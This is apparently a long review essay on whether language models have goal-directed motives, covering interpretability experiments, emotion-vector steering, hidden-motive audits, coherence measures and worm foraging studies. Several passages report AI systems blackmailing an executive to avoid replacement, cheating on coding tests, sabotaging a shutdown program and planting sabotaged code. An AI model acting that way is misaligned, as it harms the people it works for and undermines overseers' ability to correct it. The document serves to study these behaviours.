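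The goal's location therefore passes the first check but doesn't clearly pass the second. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the points where the probes had found the map, had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the result confirms that the model uses its prompt but doesn't identify the state that guides its moves. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open.

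The probe may also not have found a goal at all. A model that only had to describe the grid would need to represent where the goal square was, just as it represents the walls. The researchers could test this by telling the model to avoid that square and seeing what changes in its activations besides the planned moves. And because the prompt shows the grid and the task, the model could keep pursuing the goal from move to move without keeping track of it internally.

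The model's behaviour around the useless key remains unexplained. Of its wrong moves, 75% took it closer to the key, but only about 3% of its moves were wrong, and a random wrong move would often go towards the key as well. The model also preferred a route with a key to an equally short one without, which is stronger evidence that keys attract it. The probes couldn't show why, because they had no category for keys.

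### Emotion patterns that change decisions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) reports a clearer causal result in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion.

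On other texts, each pattern was strongest in passages that clearly involved its emotion. The patterns also depended on what a message meant, not just on its emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose in the message to a dangerous level, changing only the number, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

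The researchers then steered the model with these patterns in two kinds of situation. In the first, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs, although the released version rarely does. In the second, the model had to write code, but no honest solution could pass all the tests.

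| Change to the activations | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Stronger "desperate" | More blackmail and more cheating on the tests |
| Stronger "calm" | Less blackmail and less cheating |
| Weaker "calm" | More cheating, with outbursts in capital letters |
| Moderately stronger "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much stronger "angry" | The model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten him with |
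| Weaker "nervous" | More blackmail |

Disruption alone can't easily explain why "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects. The patterns also affected ordinary choices. Given pairs of activities from a list of 64, the model usually chose the one that produced stronger patterns for pleasant emotions. Strengthening such a pattern while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. The emotion patterns therefore pass the first three checks, and pass the third better than anything else researchers have found in the models discussed so far.

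The patterns do much less well on the fourth. Anthropic describes them as mainly "local": they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude is telling a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear and may return to Claude's own reactions when the story ends. In the coding tasks, the "desperate" pattern grew after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and faded once its code passed the tests. The failed attempts were all still in the text, so the pattern could have been responding to them afresh at every step, even though its growth looks like a mounting need.

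Local patterns fit the role account better than they fit a single lasting motive. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who has to understand a character's feelings to play the part. It found that the patterns come from the original training on text and that post-training changes when they become active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, post-training strengthened the "gloomy" and "reflective" patterns and weakened the "enthusiastic" one.

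An emotion is also different from a goal. The "desperate" pattern made the model more likely both to blackmail an executive and to cheat on a programming test. The situation set the goal, and the pattern seems to have changed what the model would do to reach it, which is closer to activation than to direction. The effect on choices between activities looks more like direction, because it made one option more attractive than another. But the researchers had to apply the pattern to that option themselves, so the result doesn't show what the model would pursue without their help.

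Anthropic says that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* calls it "debatable" whether the way a language model computes emotions can teach us about how brains do it. Liqun Luo, who leads the Stanford lab, co-wrote the study of thirst in mice.

### A motive planted on purpose

A lasting motive could also be stored in a network's weights, which stay fixed between conversations, rather than in its activations. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether they could detect such a motive by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden one, then having an auditor try to identify it. This single motive produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, asking for tips and breaking the usual conventions for writing code.

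Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the tool that the auditor used, which consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns a set of activations into a description in ordinary English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together, rewarding accurate reconstructions. Descriptions that omit something important lead to less accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions gradually become more informative during training.

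The auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with this tool and without access to the data that had planted the motive. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even when it could examine the activations in other ways. Anthropic warns that the descriptions are sometimes wrong, such as one that mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

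The planted motive passes the checks on breadth and persistence because the researchers designed it to. It passes the first check, recovery from the model's activations, only some of the time. The audit didn't test the second check, because nobody switched the motive on and off to see which behaviours followed. The audit therefore shows that researchers can sometimes recover a motive when they know one is there, but not that ordinary training produces such motives. Anthropic calls the exercise a "toy model" of the problem.

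The model may also have had either one motive or dozens of separate habits with a common theme. A boy who holds doors, writes thank-you letters and gives up his seat may want to please people, or he may have learned each of these as a rule. We could test this by putting him in a situation that none of the rules covers. If he still does whatever would please the people around him, the single motive is the better explanation, and the same test would work for a model.

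### Thoughts that a model can hold

A motive has to stay in control while a system deals with other things, so it would help to know whether a language model can keep anything in mind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it can. They started from a theory that the human brain runs many specialised processes side by side and uses a small shared "workspace" to pass selected information to all of them.

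To look for something similar in Claude, they searched for patterns of activations that prepare the model to say a particular word. For each word, they calculated how much a slight change in the activations would alter the word's chances of appearing, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand passages so that the pattern for "orange" would be one that prepares the model to say "orange" in general, not just in a single passage. They call these patterns collectively the J-space, which makes up less than a tenth of the activity in any layer.

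In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence correctly, and its internal pattern for "orange" was active while it did so. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers of the network and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a subject weakened the corresponding pattern but left it stronger than when the subject wasn't mentioned.

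The model could also lose a thought. While it read a long list of animals, the J-space filled with animal names, including some it had not yet reached. After it read a single colour, colour words largely replaced them. The researchers found that other categories also stayed active until a new one displaced them. A thought can therefore outlast the word that prompted it, but it doesn't easily survive a change of subject. Thirst can persist through an interruption, so a mouse that runs from a cat is still thirsty afterwards.

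These patterns also control what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, but replaced its pattern for "France" with the one for "China". With this one change, the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan.

So the representation of "France" passes the first three checks, and the model can keep such a representation active for as long as an instruction requires. But it isn't a motive, because a motive must also represent an outcome that the system works towards. Any piece of information can pass the checks if a system uses it widely enough, and most of the experiments in the paper concern facts, words and sums rather than such outcomes.

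A few experiments come closer to testing whether internal states set the direction of behaviour. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on an ordinary request, its J-space contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". As with the chocolate recipes, the motive had been planted. The researchers also returned to the blackmail scenario, in which the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional", and when they removed these and similar patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This probably changed what the model believed about its situation rather than what it wanted. In most runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds.

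The best candidate for a motive comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. They never trained it on the task itself, but it became less dishonest there too. Patterns for "honest" and "integrity" were now active while it worked, and removing them undid most of the improvement. We would expect this if the model had acquired a concern for honesty that guided its decisions. But the patterns might instead have marked the task as one in which an honest assistant is speaking, and that role would then explain the improvement.

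Much of the model's behaviour also does not depend on the workspace. When the researchers suppressed the workspace's most active contents throughout a text, the model could no longer reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently and recalled facts. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model read a Spanish passage. The model named the language as French but, when asked to continue the passage, wrote in Spanish. Practised skills seem to run without the workspace, much as a habit runs without a goal. Gurnee and colleagues accept that sufficiently practised bad behaviour might also bypass the workspace, so an empty workspace would not prove that a model was harmless.

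### Whether Claude organises itself around motives

Bill Harvey, who gave the running-shoe example, and others have taken Anthropic's research as a sign that Claude organises itself around motives. The researchers make the narrower claims that representations of emotions influence the model's behaviour, that a new tool makes a planted motive easier to find, and that the model has a small set of thoughts it can report and reason with. All three claims could be true of a system in which motives play only a minor part.

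Even combined, the findings don't support the broader reading, because they concern different things. To support it, a single state would have to represent an outcome, influence many decisions and persist when the subject changes, in a model that nobody had trained to have that state.

In the workspace research, Anthropic also says it doesn't know what decides which thoughts enter the J-space, which is the most important question here. For Simon, motivation was whatever controls attention, so a motive would be an obvious candidate. Anthropic has seen hints that the model's sense of itself and something like emotional reactions are involved. But a prompt that includes an instruction to think about oranges, or just a list of fruit, is also enough to bring oranges to mind.

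A direct test would start with an outcome that a model reliably chooses, such as saving pandas. Researchers would find a pattern of activations that represents achieving that outcome, strengthen it, and give the model several kinds of tasks that help achieve the outcome. If the pattern were a motive, the model should write better essays when they help save pandas, try another approach when its first attempt fails, and return to the task after an unrelated interruption. If the model only mentioned pandas more often, the pattern would be more like the representation of a concept, such as "France", than a motive, such as thirst.

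## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

If motives organise intelligent behaviour, more intelligent systems should pursue their goals more consistently, wasting less effort, getting round more obstacles and undoing less of their own work. The argument about circular preferences supports this expectation, since a more intelligent agent should notice sooner that its trades are losing money. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models have fewer circular preferences, which also fits this expectation.

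Many fears about advanced AI depend on the expectation that more capable systems will pursue their goals more consistently. In the best-known example, a company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI takes over the world because that helps it make more. An AI that kept getting distracted would be much less likely to get that far. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, called this extreme consistency "supercoherence" and doubted that it comes with intelligence. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory.

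He pointed out that people seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing a rival goal, and small changes to the prompt often changed the result. He also argued that acting only towards one goal is a severe constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

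### Asking researchers who is coherent

To test his conjecture, Sohl-Dickstein asked researchers he knew to list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explains what something does. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

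Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several problems with it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so only because we understand fewer of its actions.

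Commenters on the forum LessWrong also noticed that the survey question combined having simple goals with not working against oneself. A thermostat has one simple goal, while a large company has many and may pursue most of them well. The survey might therefore show only that intelligent systems have more goals. This would challenge the view that one goal organises everything an intelligent system does, but not Hommel's view that people act on several needs at once.

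A less coherent system can also be more effective at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. On that view, a system that coherently applies 40% of 100 units of ability is more effective than one that applies 90% of 20 units (40 against 18).

### Two ways to miss a target

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used measurements rather than these opinions. The researchers, who included Sohl-Dickstein, tested whether AI systems fail consistently, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. Most of the work took place in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

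Their method splits a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the target. Variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose we tell two delivery robots to stop at a line and run each of them many times. Robot A stops 3 metres past the line on half its runs and 5 metres past it on the rest. Robot B stops 5 metres past the line on half its runs and 3 metres short of it on the rest.

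| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | 4 m past the line | 1 m past the line |
| Bias² | 16 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 16 |
| Total error | 17 | 17 |
| Error-incoherence | 6% | 94% |

The two robots have the same total error, since the average of 3² and 5² is 17 whichever side of the line they stop on. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 1/17 for Robot A and 16/17 for Robot B. Someone watching Robot A might think it was trying to stop about 4 metres past the line, while Robot B's failures don't suggest any particular destination.

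Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models the same tasks at least 30 times each. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities.

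They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, so they knew the networks' target exactly.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that models had higher error-incoherence on questions that led them to reason for longer and on software problems that took them more actions. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about disconnection.

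Harder questions also take longer, so the difference might have come from difficulty alone. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, whoever is reasoning. A model might also reason for longer on some attempts because it is already undecided. The experiments give these explanations some support. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning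 caused the inconsistency, we would expect error-incoherence to have risen.

The results on size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no such drop in consistency on hard general-knowledge questions. In the networks that imitated the step-by-step procedure, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so a larger share of the remaining error came from variance.

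Hägele and colleagues concluded that making models larger probably won't remove this kind of inconsistency. They expect the failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry. They still think developers should worry about training an AI towards a badly chosen goal, because such an AI could fail consistently.

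### What an inconsistent failure shows

Robot B may be trying to stop exactly at the line but have unreliable brakes. If so, it has a goal but lacks the skill to reach it, and its high error-incoherence is caused by the brakes. Robot A may also be aiming at the line but have a sensor that is off by 4 metres. We can't tell from either kind of error alone whether a system has a goal or what the goal is. The same was true of the model's mistakes in the mazes that Arghal and colleagues used.

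Hägele and colleagues trained all the small networks to move towards the same point, and concluded that the larger ones learned the correct target faster than they learned to take a long series of reliable steps. So the networks with higher error-incoherence were, if anything, closer to having the right goal.

RobertM, another LessWrong writer, made several objections of this kind in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that bias due to a lack of ability is different from bias due to wanting something else, so the results from the small networks are almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would pursue the wrong goal. He also objected that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure the total. A system that hardly ever fails can have a high error-incoherence, and a broken program that always gives the same answer has none.

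One of the researchers replied that they were asking what failures look like, not how often they happen. AI companies are working hard to reduce errors, but they aren't trying to change how much of the error is variance. If a system had to fail, he preferred its failures to vary between copies and over time rather than always serve the same unwanted goal. This is a fair defence of the measure as a guide to some kinds of risk, but error-incoherence still doesn't test whether goals organise behaviour, because it leaves out consistent success, which is also evidence of a goal.

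The researchers accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the term "incoherence" had misled readers and that they had overstated some implications, especially in a hastily written blog post. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes a way to separate the causes of inconsistent failures. A model may lose track of its instructions during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. We could test for the first cause by repeating the instructions just before the decision that went wrong. If the model then gets it right, it was able to pursue the goal but had stopped taking it into account. The post predicts that most inconsistent failures on long tasks are of this type, but nobody appears to have run the test.

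### A score that rises with accuracy

The arithmetic is also a problem. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed multiple-choice results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 and found that whenever a model's most common answer is right, the method counts practically all its errors on that question as variance. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore scores about 100%, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 12.5%.

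Error-incoherence over a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model is right seven times out of ten on five of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. It departs from its usual answer 15 times and is wrong 65 times, so its error-incoherence is 15/65, or 23%. The larger model is right nine times out of ten on every question. It departs from its usual answer 10 times, and those are its only wrong answers, so its error-incoherence is 100%. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is much higher.

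The coding results have a similar problem, even though they use the ordinary formula. If a model's program passes a test 90% of the time, its error is 0.1, its bias² is 0.1² = 0.01, and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09/0.1 = 90%. If the program passes 10% of the time, its error-incoherence is 10%. For any single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it must rise as the model improves.

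Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the multiple-choice results, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model in every family than for the smallest, so the larger models were more consistent. This removes most of the evidence that larger language models are less consistent. The finding about longer reasoning is less vulnerable, because models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, which should have tended to lower their scores.

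### Using the abilities a system has

A better test of the original prediction would allow for differences in skill. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't, since an agent that tries hard and fails can get the same low score as one that doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked instead how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

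goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded how accurate it was. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

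Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, and a model using its full measuring ability would average 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16.2 cm, it has achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 2 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 60%. A model that measures poorly can still score 100% if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. All eight took fewer measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and the length of the text they had to read didn't explain this.

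The score also differed from performance. In a task that required models to plan two towers and then build them despite random interference, none performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all of the ability they had. GPT-4o followed a building plan almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than the others on the whole task, so it scored lower. Across the models, ability and goal-directedness were not strongly related, which counts against the prediction that more capable systems pursue goals more fully. But eight models are too few to settle the question, and these are now old.

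The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across four tasks. Models with higher scores also tended to rebuild a fallen tower more often. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, which the predictive claim requires. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, though, so the finding might not extend to writing or research.

Low scores may have causes other than weak motives. The researchers measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, and post-training may have taught the models to keep their work short. A model that stops measuring early could be trading accuracy for speed, as people do, or it could have a habit of moving on. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues also assume that a model tries harder on a small task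 than on a large one. If some models try harder on the larger task, the measure will overestimate their goal-directedness.

### Models that contradict themselves

A model whose answers vary may not be inconsistent, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. Graham and colleagues give an example in which models sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down before they had finished their work. The sabotage, which looked like a desire to survive, largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that shutting down mattered more than finishing.

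To rule out such explanations as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model grouped replies that one person could sincerely hold together. The model has one position if all 20 replies agree, and two if they split evenly between two incompatible views. For uneven splits, the researchers calculated an effective number of positions that gives less weight to rare replies.

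Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, averaged 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had trained on narrow sets of examples were much less consistent. The one trained on flawed code averaged about 2.4 positions. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. In some answers about its goals, it described itself as wanting power, and in others as willing to break rules only to do good.

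A model trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography often named him when asked "Who are you?", but it was just as likely to name him when the user asked "Who am I?" A model with a stable role should distinguish itself from the user. This result weakens the suggestion that such training gives a model a villain's goals, since the model may just bring up Hitler and related ideas whatever the question. The rate of harmful answers can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model with a settled aim and one that gives inconsistent accounts of itself may produce equally many.

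Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the contradictions. The models trained on flawed code and on cheating at tasks lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a maths test, but most of the others lost almost nothing and still contradicted themselves. Two models with a political slant became about as consistent as the original when the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary data into their training. Consistency therefore seems to depend on how broad a model's training is as well as how capable it is.

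Graham and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. Their idea of a clear answer tends to match what post-training teaches, so their test favours ordinary assistants. Giving the same advice about drink-driving 20 times also requires no sustained effort, so a model could do it by following a well-learned role, without any goal that lasts beyond the reply.

### Longer and longer tasks

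The strongest evidence for the original prediction is that AI agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It estimates that this was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell how far the model exceeds that.

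Success on longer tasks doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' main finding, though one commenter on RobertM's post asked how anyone could think that capable agents are becoming less coherent while AI companies compete to do well on this test. A model may complete more tasks than its predecessor and still fail unpredictably on those that remain too long for it.

A model can also complete longer tasks without having stronger motives. Suppose a task has many steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has an even chance of completing 693. Making a tenth as many mistakes lets it do tasks ten times as long, even if nothing about its goals has changed.

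Real agents can also notice mistakes and try another approach, which is closer to what we mean by pursuing a goal. To separate this from greater accuracy, researchers could introduce the same mistake into the work of older and newer models and compare how often they return to the task. If newer models recover more often even when the older ones have the skills to fix the mistake, the newer models are pursuing the goal more consistently.

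We also can't tell from an agent's persistence which goal it is pursuing. In August 2026, METR reported that agents involved in a security incident seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how an evaluation scored their work.

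## Whether likeness between people and models is independent evidence

Bill Harvey's running-shoe essay on MediaVillage also draws on agreement between two fields rather than on any single experiment. Researchers who study people have concluded for decades that motives organise behaviour, and Harvey says Anthropic's researchers have now reached a similar idea about Claude through "an entirely independent line of scientific inquiry". If fields with such different starting points agree, he argues, motivation is probably a principle of intelligence itself and not just a fact about human beings.

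Harvey self-published the essay, and his firm, RMT, sells advertising research based on motives, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He doesn't name the Anthropic paper he refers to, and Anthropic's findings are narrower than his account of them. The essay therefore sets out the argument but isn't evidence for it. But someone could make the same argument with better evidence, so we need to know how independent the two fields are.

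### What a second witness adds

A witness to an accident says the car was red. Suppose she is three times as likely to say this if it was red as if it wasn't. If we started with even odds, we should now be 75% sure it was red. If a second, equally reliable witness saw the accident himself and also says the car was red, the odds rise to nine to one, and we should be 90% sure. But if he only repeats what she told him, we should still be 75% sure.

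Harvey's argument draws evidence from psychology and from research on language models. If models resemble people because they learned from people, these two sources are not fully independent. The models might still have real motives, just as a child may really want a toy because her friends want it. But motives copied from people would be weak evidence that intelligence produces motives by itself.

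### What models learn from people

Language models learn from what people have written about their motives, so we should expect them to talk about motives as people do, even if nothing inside them works like a motive. When Nahum and colleagues asked models to explain their ratings, one wrote that it was highly motivated to plan a holiday because this was "a fun and creative task", which is the kind of thing people often say about planning holidays.

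Post-training also affects how a model describes itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. The researchers acknowledge that the models may only have been playing the role they were given. Because the preference changed with the model's assumed identity, it is poor evidence of a lasting motive.

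The questions come from people too. Nahum and colleagues had models rate interest, challenge, mastery, fear and value because psychologists already use these to study human motivation. A model can't use such a form to report a motive that people lack. The form didn't force the ratings into the groups "want" and "able", but those groups could also have come from human writing. Ratings of interest and challenge correlated at 0.92, and ratings of mastery and fear at −0.85. People often describe interesting work as challenging, and they rarely fear doing badly at something they have mastered.

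### What people expect to motivate a machine

Nahum and colleagues also surveyed 162 people in the UK and the US about 60 of the tasks. Each person rated 15 tasks from 1 to 5, either for how motivated a typical human would be to do them or for how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected to motivate humans and at 0.39 with what they expected to motivate AI. The two sets of expectations were not significantly correlated with each other (−0.13), so each accounted for a different part of the variance in the models' ratings, and together they explained 43% of it.

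One of the tasks was volunteering at an animal shelter. People expected humans to be highly motivated to do this and AI to be unmotivated, but the models' ratings of their own motivation were high. A language model can't walk a dog or clean a cage, so its rating makes more sense as a prediction of what a person would say than as a report of its own motives.

Nahum and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces these patterns. They suggest that models learn about human motivation mainly from ordinary text, and that later training brings their ratings closer to what people expect of AI. If so, people are the source of both the models' resemblance to humans and their resemblance to what humans expect of AI.

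The correlation with expectations about AI may also reflect ability. The researchers told participants to assume that the typical human could do each task, but didn't tell them to assume the same of AI, so participants may have rated AI as unmotivated to do things it can't do. The models also gave low ratings to many impossible tasks, so shared knowledge of what AI can do could explain part of the correlation.

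The two expectations left 57% of the variance in the models' ratings unexplained. Some of this is probably noise, but we should also look there for motives that models didn't copy. A strong preference that nobody would predict from human tastes or from writing about AI would support Harvey better than another resemblance to people would. Researchers found an aversion to real estate tasks in some models, which might be an example, though many people find such work dull too.

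### Understanding motives without having them

A language model may be good at reasoning about motives it doesn't have, as a novelist can be. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning with 600 multiple-choice questions about 200 situations. Some questions gave a person's behaviour and asked for the motive, some gave the motive and asked for the behaviour, and the hardest asked for both.

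In one situation, a country singer with strong ties to her community is visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas and cooking with the chefs. The agreed answer was that she would write a song about the experience to feel closer to her community. GPT-4o chose a charity concert instead. Yong and colleagues thought this was too idealistic, because nothing in the story suggested she wanted to raise money.

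GPT-4o still scored 81%, the highest of the 29 models Yong and colleagues tested. Across ten of the stronger models, average scores were highest for bodily needs (79%) and lowest for love and belonging (68%). Reasoning step by step lowered most models' scores, perhaps because people usually answer such questions by intuition. These figures don't measure how often a model would misjudge people in everyday life. Yong and colleagues used models' answers to select a balance of easy and hard questions, and they didn't test any of today's leading models.

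Even a perfect score would add little support to the convergence argument. The questions are based on two theories of human needs, and the right answer is the one most people agree on, so a model that had learned only from people could get them all right. Having a motive also doesn't require being able to answer such questions, since a thirsty mouse has a motive and couldn't answer any of them.

### Before and after post-training

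Researchers can learn where a resemblance comes from by comparing models before and after post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of about 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. In one experiment, people judged whether strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people made.

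In almost every comparison, the model predicted people better before post-training. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap for models trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Models became slightly less like people during post-training, as we would expect if the resemblance comes mainly from human text. Post-training rewards models for solving problems and satisfying users, so human-like motives would naturally appear at this stage if they arose because they were useful. The comparison is only indirect evidence about motives, though, because it covers many kinds of behaviour besides motivated choice.

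Comparing preferences before and after post-training is harder. According to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three models picked the first option listed for at least 94.9% of questions before any post-training. If clear preferences appeared later, an experimenter might think that post-training had created them, when the models had only learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

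Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment avoids this problem because the model only had to continue a text. The preference for harmless tasks that it revealed seems to come from post-training, but developers decide what post-training rewards, so the preference isn't independent of people either. The effects of post-training also vary between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models became more willing to accommodate personal preferences after post-training, more so than other model families. This evidence is only correlational, but it doesn't suggest that all models are converging on the same preferences.

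### Hungry worms

Animals don't learn from human writing, so they are a better source of independent evidence. Suri's example was the worm *C. elegans*, which crosses unpleasant barriers more readily when hungry. In *Metabolic state modulates risky foraging behavior*, Price, Braco and colleagues (2026) put ten worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which worms avoid because it draws water out of them, and placed a food smell outside. After 15 minutes they counted how many worms had left the ring.

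Well-fed worms mostly stayed inside the ring. Significantly more crossed it after only 30 minutes without food, and three hours had a stronger effect than one. Hunger had much less effect on worms with a faulty version of a receptor that resembles the human insulin receptor. An internal state can therefore change how much risk even a very simple animal takes for food.

Worms also take effort into account. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to grow unusually long bacteria, which took more swallowing to eat. The worms preferred normal bacteria when both kinds were equally dense, preferred the long ones when these were twice as dense, and had no clear preference when they were 1.5 times as dense. The long bacteria were therefore worth about two-thirds as much to the worms as normal ones (1 ÷ 1.5), and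 this figure correctly predicted which other pairs of densities would leave them indifferent.

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, used a test from economics to check whether worms' choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. Suppose a shopper buys four apples when she could have had three oranges for the same money. If she later buys three oranges when four apples would have cost less, no fixed set of utilities can explain both purchases. The researchers offered worms two kinds of bacteria in varying amounts and found that the worms' choices passed the test.

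Katzen and colleagues say this doesn't show that worms reason about their choices. They explain the behaviour partly by simple steering, in which a worm bends its head further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Earlier studies also found many inconsistencies in worms' choices between smells, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices to processes within single sensory neurons. A few simple mechanisms might therefore produce much of what looks like a worm weighing up what it wants.

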